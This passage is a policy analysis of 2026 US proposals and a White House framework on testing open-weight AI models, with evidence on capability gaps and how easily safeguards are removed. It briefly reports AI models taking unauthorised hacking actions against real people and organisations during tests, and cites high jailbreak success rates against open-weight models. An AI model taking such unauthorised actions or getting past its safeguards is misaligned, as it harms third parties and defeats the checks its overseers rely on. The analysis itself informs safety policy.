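*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks among Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

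A scope based on capability would, on its face, include an open-weight model as capable as the leading closed ones. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies with models that advanced, which suggests that in practice the bill would mainly affect developers of closed models. A duty of care could still be demanding for an open-weight developer. If a court asked whether the developer had designed its model to prevent a foreseeable catastrophe, the developer would have trouble relying on safeguards that anyone could remove in an afternoon.

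**Anthropic's draft.** In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed the draft and described it as the proposals from its June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That framework's thresholds depend on compute and company finances. If the draft keeps them, it would cover open-weight and closed laboratories above the thresholds on the same terms.

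The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers, but its longer list of dangers includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

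The procedure is also slower because the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Hashim reports that the court would also have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

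There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because an administration that could block models on its own could misuse that power against a company it disliked. Hashim thinks that worry explains much of the draft. But delay does more harm when the model is open-weight. If the developer publishes while the court is still considering the petition, a later order can stop only further distribution. A drafter could address both concerns by letting the government impose a short pause before release and requiring a court to approve any extension.

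Hashim's other main criticism is that evaluators could certify themselves without meeting any government standard. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after the criticism. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the language overriding state law was "not precise enough".

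Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the **SAFE AI Act** on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, announced in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and add civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy said that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Unlike the other three proposals, the bill would let states adopt stronger rules, and Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

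The November announcement doesn't mention open weights. None of the duties the sponsors announced would by itself end open-weight releases, so the claim that the bill would end them has to rest on the detailed wording of its duties. A developer that publishes weights can still write a framework, report the incidents it learns of and accept an outside review before release. An emergency power aimed at particular dangerous models would not affect other releases.

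Two kinds of clause would make the claim true for models above the threshold, without affecting those below it. One is a duty to keep control of every copy, the issue that arose over SB 1047. The other is a safety standard that a model must meet even after someone has deliberately removed its safeguards, if frontier models generally have dangerous abilities without those safeguards. The second is harder to dismiss as a drafting mistake because it addresses the actual risk of releasing such a model.

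### Neutral duties that fall harder on open-weight developers

Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban on open models while wanting to ban everything that makes them good. The accusation fits some legal duties better than others, often because of a few words in how the duty is written.

| Duty | Wording an open-weight developer can meet | Wording it can't meet |
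|---|---|---|
| Monitoring use | Review complaints, public reports and known cases of misuse | Monitor all use of the model |
| Withdrawing a model | Stop offering it and ask known hosts to remove it | Ensure that no copy remains in use |
| Reporting incidents | Report within 72 hours of learning of an incident | Report within 72 hours of the incident |
| Correcting a fault | Publish a corrected version and warn users | Ensure that every user installs the correction |

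The FRONTIER Act takes the first approach to incident reports. The 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If a criminal uses a downloaded model to plan an attack, the developer may first hear of it from the police or a newspaper, and the period begins then. The developer can comply, but the government will probably receive fewer and later reports about open models than about closed ones. The bill partly makes up for this by letting members of the public report incidents too.

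However, the bill's definition of an incident includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, which could cause trouble. Removing a model's safeguards is arguably an incident if the licence forbids it, but arguably not if the licence allows any change. A developer that forbids it would have to report each case it hears about, and could reduce its paperwork by dropping the prohibition, which is the opposite of what the law should encourage. Limiting this item to non-public weights, as the bill already does in its security duty, would solve the problem. A separate item could then cover modifications that lead to serious harm, whatever the licence allows.

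Rules that open-weight developers can meet also give the public less protection after release. A legislature that wants the same level of safety from open and closed models has to require more of open-weight developers before release, through stricter tests or a waiting period. Those requirements would be a heavier burden, but developers could meet them.

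## The White House's full exemption and the arguments over it

The Trump administration set up a voluntary review that reportedly exempts open-weight models, however capable they are, while members of Congress drafted bills that treat open and closed models alike. Most public information about the exemption comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### The June order

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May 2026 but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30 (Semafor, 2026, *Trump signs AI order after delay*).

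The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to produce a test and a procedure. The test is a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The procedure is voluntary and has three steps:

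1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for developing or publishing models. It doesn't mention open or closed weights. Officials made that distinction later, in the framework, and could presumably change it without a new order.

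Only cyber capabilities count toward the benchmark, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below it. The procedure could work for open weights, since a developer could let the government test its model, offer it to trusted partners through a hosted service, and publish the weights afterward.

The order sets no penalty for developers who decline to take part, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that these developers may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. The administration also had other ways to apply pressure. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the administration used export controls in June against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing the company to withdraw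 them from public access.

### The August framework and what followed

The administration finished the framework by 1 August and presented it to selected companies on 4 August. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that its text explicitly states that it does not restrict open models after release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes the exemption as covering open models made by US companies. Ramkumar's unnamed sources expected the framework to cover the most powerful models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not those from Meta or SpaceX.

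The scheme is voluntary, so the exemption doesn't relieve open-weight developers of any duty, and it may deny them a benefit. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could still submit a model. Some people in the industry thought the exemption could hurt open-weight developers by steering customers toward closed models that looked "government-approved".

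The secrecy drew criticism from people who disagree about regulation. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. In September more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the previews had largely excluded smaller and open-source developers. Developers who hadn't seen the framework couldn't plan around its scope rule.

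The exemption looked provisional from the start, since officials reportedly said at the 4 August meeting that they might add open models later. On 12 August, WIRED reported in *The White House Is Going to Expand Its AI Policy* that they would do so once open models reached the frontier. That would make the exemption conditional, but it is unclear whose models count. In Raschka's comparison, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 when Kimi came out, so the condition has arguably been met if any open model counts, but it may not have been if only American models do.

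In late August a senior NSA official said on the record that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. The statement didn't change the framework's scope. The framework's text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026).

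On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Nvidia publishes open-weight models and Meta has published them in the past, so the accord covers some companies that the framework may not. But it relies on companies to police themselves. By early December, the administration had announced no change to the exemption.

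### The 2024 report and the 2026 open letter

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, published an earlier government study of open weights, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it did not rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence on marginal risk and be ready to act. The study addressed whether to restrict publication, not whether to test models before release, and it judged the models of 2024, which were far less capable than those of late 2026.

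The debate revived in July 2026, after Axios reported that officials had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies published a letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It began with 77 signatories, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and Hugging Face, according to PPC Land (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) puts the number at 235 by early August and credits Microsoft with organising the letter.

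The letter's signatories argue that open weights benefit the economy by letting more organisations build on advanced models, increasing competition, and giving customers control over the tools they depend on. They concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can also fail or be breached, that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure", and that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'. They ask the government to avoid premature restrictions.

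Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement the company published. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He instead wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

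The letter and the statement conflict less than the publicity around them suggested. Both the signatories and Amodei oppose prohibition. OpenAI signed the letter even though its June blueprint would have the government evaluate the most capable models before release. The letter supports a testing exemption only if a mandatory test counts as a "premature restriction". That depends partly on what happens when a model fails, which Amodei's statement leaves open.

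### Cost to developers

The independent researcher Burak Oktenli gives the fullest published defence of the exemption in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026). Oktenli argues that large companies can absorb months of legal and compliance costs, but smaller American developers and research groups can't.

A capability exemption like the one Amodei describes would protect nearly all of them, but not a small company with a model near the frontier. For such a company, the delay could matter more than the paperwork. If its model was two months behind the best closed one, a review that added 30 days would widen the gap to three months. The delay would be shorter if the review ran alongside the developer's own final checks.

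In August, Sacks predicted that an AI regulator would create "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". He called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Kahn accepts that big chains probably comply more easily, but thinks the public is still better off with the rules.

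The comparison doesn't address the concern about queues, which depend on how many testers the government employs. A law could set a deadline and let the developer release the model if the government missed it. That is a reasonable compromise for a closed model, because the government can finish testing after the launch and the developer can still act on the results. But if the government missed the deadline for an open-weight model, the developer could release it untested, and the release would be permanent. Lawmakers would do better to fund enough testers or allow one short extension.

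### Research, customer control and concentration of power

Open weights let outside researchers repeat one another's experiments. Testing before release only delays that work, unless the results persuade the developer to keep the weights private. Outside research cannot replace a pre-release test, because by the time researchers find a dangerous ability, other people already have copies of the model.

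Amodei also disputes the letter's claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Both could be true of different safeguards. Researchers with the weights can find flaws that a company missed, but they can't install a fix on everyone else's copy.

The argument from customer control became stronger in June, when the US government temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5. The British government then began studying how losing access to leading American models would harm the country, according to unnamed sources in a Financial Times report that Kahn summarises. A hospital or power company running downloaded weights on its own machines would have been much harder to cut off. Oktenli adds that federal agencies can adapt an open model without depending on one supplier's finances or policies. Testing before release would deny customers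 these benefits only for models that failed and were kept off the market.

The argument about concentration of power is harder to weigh. Sacks wrote that he and his allies think frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", while Amodei thinks it is "too powerful to distribute". Amodei accepts that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing hardware. But he argues that open weights only partly solve this, since people still need hardware to run them. They do, but many companies can buy or rent the hardware to run a model and far fewer can afford to train one, so open weights still spread some of the power.

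A government review can concentrate power too. If officials can delay or discourage a release, they gain influence over who has advanced AI, and a secret procedure makes it hard to tell whether they use it fairly. This worry supports published rules and a right of appeal, but not an exemption for one kind of model, because an unfair official could still pressure developers of the other kind.

### Competition with China

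Supporters of the exemption argue that if American open-weight developers face tests and Chinese ones don't, more of the world will build on Chinese models. Oktenli expects China to gain from anything that makes American open models slower, more expensive or less predictable to release. Sacks expects China not to adopt the same constraints.

But the exemption also gives Chinese companies an advantage over American developers of closed models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, told Axios that the treatment of open models could give Chinese companies a boost (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same, and that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

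Both effects come from testing only some of the models that compete with each other. If the government tests only American closed models, all open models gain an advantage. If it tests every American model, Chinese models do. Only a rule that also covered Chinese models would treat all competitors alike, and whether American law can cover them is a separate problem. Amodei thinks tests would need to be global to be effective, and sees some hope of cooperation because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks made with AI.

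The size of the disadvantage depends on how long testing takes. A year's delay could decide which country's models people use, but a month's delay is unlikely to, especially if customers value the test results.

### Modified copies and the summer's incidents

Oktenli's most distinctive argument is that testing an open model achieves little. A closed model stays under one company's control, so a reviewer can examine a specific product. After an open release, people fine-tune the model, compress it to run on smaller machines, and connect it to other software. A federal test of the original could be out of date within days and still make users think the government had approved the version they were running.

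He is right that a pass shouldn't become a mark of approval for every copy. But a test of the original can show what attackers would start with. Testers can also fine-tune the model themselves, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models, to estimate how dangerous a modified copy could become. That estimate may become too low as methods improve. Test results for closed models can also become outdated, since developers update the models and connect them to new tools.

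Oktenli would instead concentrate government tests on high-risk deployments, meaning working systems with access to networks, passwords or other tools. That makes sense for a hospital or a power company, but it can't work for someone planning an attack, who won't submit the system for inspection. The government's last chance to test the model that person will use is before its weights are released.

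He also wants open-weight developers to publish evaluations that others can repeat, along with digital fingerprints that identify the exact version tested. If developers did this before release, they would already have done most of the work of a pre-release test. The piece ends by arguing that capability should trigger scrutiny, but exempting open-weight models departs from that principle whenever an open model is as capable as a covered closed one.

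He also points out that the summer's best-known incidents involved closed models. Mitchell reported that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days in the July break-in by two OpenAI models. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Nolan.

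These cases show that keeping weights private doesn't make a model safe. They are weak evidence that open models are safer, because they happened when testers ran some of the most capable models available with reduced safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open model of similar ability can reduce its safeguards too. Incidents with open models are also less likely to become known, because no company has records of what every copy does.

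The White House review might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in either, because it happened while OpenAI was still evaluating the models internally. Companies were reportedly told on 4 August to submit models when they are close to release, which may be after the riskiest internal tests. The incidents are a good argument for better containment during testing, however the developer plans to release the model.

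### Weights that nobody can withdraw

The main argument against the exemption is that open release is irreversible. The July letter's signatories accept this but argue that closed models have risks too, because outsiders may not notice when one fails. Attackers can also steal a closed model's weights, although better security can reduce that risk.

How much irreversibility matters depends on a release's marginal risk. The concern is the release that first makes a dangerous ability freely available. A full exemption exempts that release from testing, along with all the harmless ones.

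Developers also can't monitor what people do with downloaded weights. Monitoring of closed models has limits too. PPC Land notes that Anthropic has admitted it often identifies accounts copying its models through distillation only after they have taken a good deal, partly because the operators use large numbers of fake accounts. A patient attacker might avoid detection in the same way. Still, Anthropic can close the accounts it finds, while the developer of an open-weight model can't cut off someone who has already downloaded it.

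A third objection is that the exemption rewards releasing a model without testing it. This incentive varies a lot between companies. The closed laboratory in the earlier invented comparison earns $20 billion a year. A 30-day delay could put off at most about $1.6 billion of that, and the company would risk far more by giving its model away, so it is unlikely to publish weights just to avoid a review. The start-up earns $5 million and publishes its weights anyway, so it qualifies for the exemption without changing its plans and has one less reason to test. The effect is smaller under a voluntary scheme, since any developer can decline the review. If Congress made the review mandatory and kept the exemption, companies between these two extremes would have more reason to choose open release.

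### Commercial interests and the charge of regulatory capture

Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, arguing that it uses fear of AI to win rules that it can afford to follow and its rivals can't. In July he wrote on X that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source had told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models every three to five months. The source didn't name them, and Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban.

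Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to overload start-ups with paperwork, but it is less convincing about well-funded open-weight developers close to the frontier. Those developers are the competitors most likely to take Anthropic's customers, and its proposed rules would often cover them.

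Companies on both sides stand to gain from the policies they support:

| Speaker | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Test all sufficiently capable models | Sells access to closed models and competes with free ones |
| OpenAI | Signed the July letter, but also wants government tests | Sells closed models and has published some open ones |
| Nvidia | Signed the July letter | Sells the chips that people use to run models, and publishes its own |
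| Microsoft | Organised the July letter | Rents out computing power, including to customers who run open models |
| David Sacks | Opposes a new AI regulator | Co-founded Craft Ventures, a firm that invests in technology companies |

Anthropic has a large financial interest in the outcome. Its revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Decoder says OpenAI has a similar interest, because mandatory reviews would favour large companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Nvidia also had access to the people making the decision. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before the briefing, and its staff attended the meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

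None of this shows that anyone is insincere, and a company can profit from a sound policy. But drafters should check whom each proposed clause would burden and look for evidence that doesn't come from companies with a commercial interest in the outcome.

### The safe-harbour proposal

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), an October proposal by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer for the conservative Manhattan Institute, tries to promote open weights and testing together. Leading laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, or legal protection that would let competitors cooperate against security threats, including Chinese theft and distillation of their models. The proposal would grant this protection, but laboratories that used it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models had passed independent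 risk evaluations.

They argue that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are too irregular to plan around. Regular releases would give developers an American alternative, and competition among the companies hosting the models would keep prices low.

The proposal treats support for open weights as compatible with testing them. But it would apply only to laboratories that wanted the antitrust protection. A company that already publishes its weights and doesn't need to cooperate with rivals could continue without an evaluation, so the proposal can't replace a general scope rule.

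The schedule could also conflict with the tests. A laboratory that has promised a model by June will want it to pass in May, and so will the customers waiting for it. A law based on this proposal would have to specify what happens if the model fails. It could let the laboratory keep its promise by publishing a less capable model, which would avoid putting pressure on the evaluators.

### Disagreements of fact and of value

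Evidence could settle some of this dispute. Records from the voluntary reviews would show how long testing takes and what it costs. Testers could examine popular modified copies a few months after release and compare the results with predictions based on the original. Researchers could also study whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, though the answer may differ by danger. Someone who finds a software flaw can often fix it quickly. Amodei argues that biology is different, because attackers might soon be able to make a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while a defence would take years.

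Better evidence would not settle the whole argument, because people who agreed on the facts could still disagree about what risks a society may impose on its members. Suppose both sides agreed that publishing a certain model would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1.2 in 1,000, and would also save its users $10 billion a year. One person could accept that risk for cheaper AI and less dependence on a few companies, while another could reject it because the people harmed would never have agreed to it.

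They might also disagree about what to do before there is evidence. Amodei wants tests to establish whether open models are more dangerous, while the July letter asks the government not to restrict them prematurely. The first approach puts the burden of proof on developers, and the second puts it on the government. Asking developers for evidence first makes sense if testing is quick and a mistake can't be reversed. The case for making the government prove the danger is stronger if testing is slow or officials can use it to favour particular companies.

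## What tests show about the risks of released weights

Researchers have begun to test some of the factual claims in the dispute over open weights. They have good measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking, and of how poorly safeguards hold up. They know much less about biological risks, and less still about how often people misuse models they have downloaded.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

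Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in months, by finding when closed models reached an open-weight model's score. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many benchmarks, put the average gap at three months in October 2025. By May 2026 its estimate was four months, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These figures are rough, since the plausible range for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, was 148 to 159 points, which overlaps with GPT-5.5's range of 155 to 166.

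Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model published in January 2026, used an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which, like DeepSeek-V3's compute, is below the EU's threshold. In the same data, it scored slightly higher than Grok 4, a closed model from six months earlier that used roughly 86 times as much compute, although Epoch AI calls its estimate of Grok 4's compute speculative.

The most detailed comparison of the cyber abilities of open-weight and closed models is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks suited someone like a data analyst with no security training, and the hardest required ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier.

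The testers also ran each model ten times on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulations of this kind.

CAISI (2026) tested GLM-5.2 and found that its general abilities matched those of a closed model from December 2025 and its cyber abilities matched those of one from February 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, gives the most recent figure, based on GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

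| Source | Date | General gap | Cyber gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months | Not measured |
| UK AISI | January to September 2025 releases | Not measured | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months | Not measured |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Not measured | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | 6 months | 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Not measured | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in cyber than in general ability, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind in cyber. Someone drafting a rule could plan on a gap of about half a year and expect it to vary by several months between models.

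Average scores can also make a model look safer than it is. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average. Yet Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of its ten runs.

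If one attempt in ten succeeds, an attacker who makes 22 independent attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90). UK AISI estimated that a run with GLM-5.2 cost $46, so 22 runs would cost about $1,000. But the one-in-ten rate comes from only ten runs, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders. In a real company, defenders might notice the first few failed attempts and block the rest.

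Measurements for biology are scarcer. The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind closed models in both biology and cyber, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. UK AISI warns against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other abilities.

If tests of a closed model reveal a new dangerous ability, a gap of several months gives the regulator some time to prepare a test for it before an open-weight model is likely to have the same ability. This helps only if the rule then requires someone to test the open-weight model.

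### How well safeguards survive

Testers have easily bypassed the safeguards of recent open-weight models, even without modifying the models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

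Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but government testers reported similar results. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and UK AISI reported that safeguards barely impeded its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The comparison with Claude is somewhat uneven, because the developer of a closed model can run filters on its own servers.

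CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may be more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. But it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. CAISI added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards no matter how well it resists jailbreaks.

Developers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. Tse and colleagues reviewed this research and concluded that people can often undo current safeguards with very little effort. Techniques meant to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge tend to obscure the knowledge rather than remove it. Even well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless data. Some evaluations have also made safeguards look more durable than they were, so a developer's report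 that its safeguards survived an attack is weak evidence if the attack was weak.

Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. Tests of open-weight models with their safeguards in place therefore become more misleading as the models get larger.

The largest models are harder to misuse because running them, and especially fine-tuning them, takes expensive hardware and skilled staff. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the direct risk to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But one such group could remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified version for everyone else.

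### Keeping dangerous knowledge out in training

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, removing text related to biological threats from the training data for some, and then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge.

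The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times the resistance of safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information when given it, for example through a search tool.

The result is encouraging, but a well-funded group could mount much larger attacks. By the usual formula, training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or about seven hours on a single H100 chip at 50% utilisation. The models were also far smaller than the flagship open-weight models of 2026, so the study can't show how well filtering would work in those.

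Filtering training data works better against some dangers than others. A developer can remove specialised texts on pathogens without making a model much worse at most tasks. Hacking skill is harder to separate from the ordinary programming skill that customers want. Z.AI, for example, titled its announcement of GLM-5.3 "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities".

Filtering also deprives legitimate biologists of knowledge they might need. Modular training could avoid this by placing selected abilities in separate parts of the model. A company could then publish a general model and keep the biology module for vetted researchers. Anthropic and the technology company AE Studio described such a method in July 2026 in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Amodei's statement for Anthropic cites it as a possible way to make open-weight models safer, but Tse and colleagues note that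 researchers have demonstrated it only at small scale.

Neither method is a good reason to exempt a model from testing, since only a test can show whether the ability is missing. The tester should report how much further training it took to restore the ability or, if the ability never returned, how much training they tried. A developer that filtered its data well would then pass more easily.

### Documented misuse

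The clearest evidence of harm from open weights involves image generators rather than frontier language models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were using openly available models on their own computers to make child sexual abuse images.

Attackers have used language models in a few documented cyberattacks. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware that used an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen series to write its commands. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. The attackers reached the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, which could have blocked them but would have had no way to do so if they had run the model themselves.

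Reports of misuse can be mistaken. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware built around gpt-oss-20b, but the ransomware turned out to be a prototype made by researchers at New York University.

Özcan and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety. If open releases had raised the chance of a catastrophic attack to 2% a year, there would still be a 94% chance of seeing no such attack in three years (0.98^3), so three years without one is only weak evidence that the risk is close to zero rather than 2%. Data on smaller incidents would be more informative, but nobody has a reliable count because developers can't see how people use downloaded models.

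Controlled tests can show what misuse is possible. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but hadn't yet reached users. The test doesn't show that criminals are doing the same, but it gives software makers a reason to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

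Open-weight models have also helped defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's models after safeguards on leading American models prevented their use for the work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Little data supports either claim, and a single investigation can't establish whether attackers or defenders gain more.

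### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

Marginal risk is always a comparison:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk in the baseline

The choice of baseline can determine how risky a release appears. In a hypothetical example, moderately skilled people attempt 100 simulated cyberattacks with whatever AI they can obtain. A developer wants to release a new open-weight model that would let them complete 44.

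| Baseline | Completed before the release | Completed after it | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing open-weight models are available | 40 | 44 | 4 |
| Only closed models are available, with safeguards on | 15 | 44 | 29 |

The release adds little risk compared with existing open-weight models, but a great deal compared with a world that has only closed models. The first comparison is the right one for predicting the effect of this release, because nobody can withdraw the open-weight models that already exist. The second is right for judging a policy of allowing open releases in general.

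The useful comparison is between the new model and the help attackers can actually get, which depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. Comparing the new model with a closed one whose safeguards are off would be misleading, because most attackers can't use the closed model that way. If the best closed model completed 55 attacks in that condition, the new release would look weaker and appear to add no risk.

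Small increases can add up if the baseline moves with each release. Suppose a rule exempts any open-weight model that adds no more than five completed attacks to the baseline. If the baseline starts at 15, five releases that each add five would raise it to 40, and none of them would need a test. A regulator could prevent this by also limiting the total increase since a fixed date. If that limit were ten, the third release would need a test.

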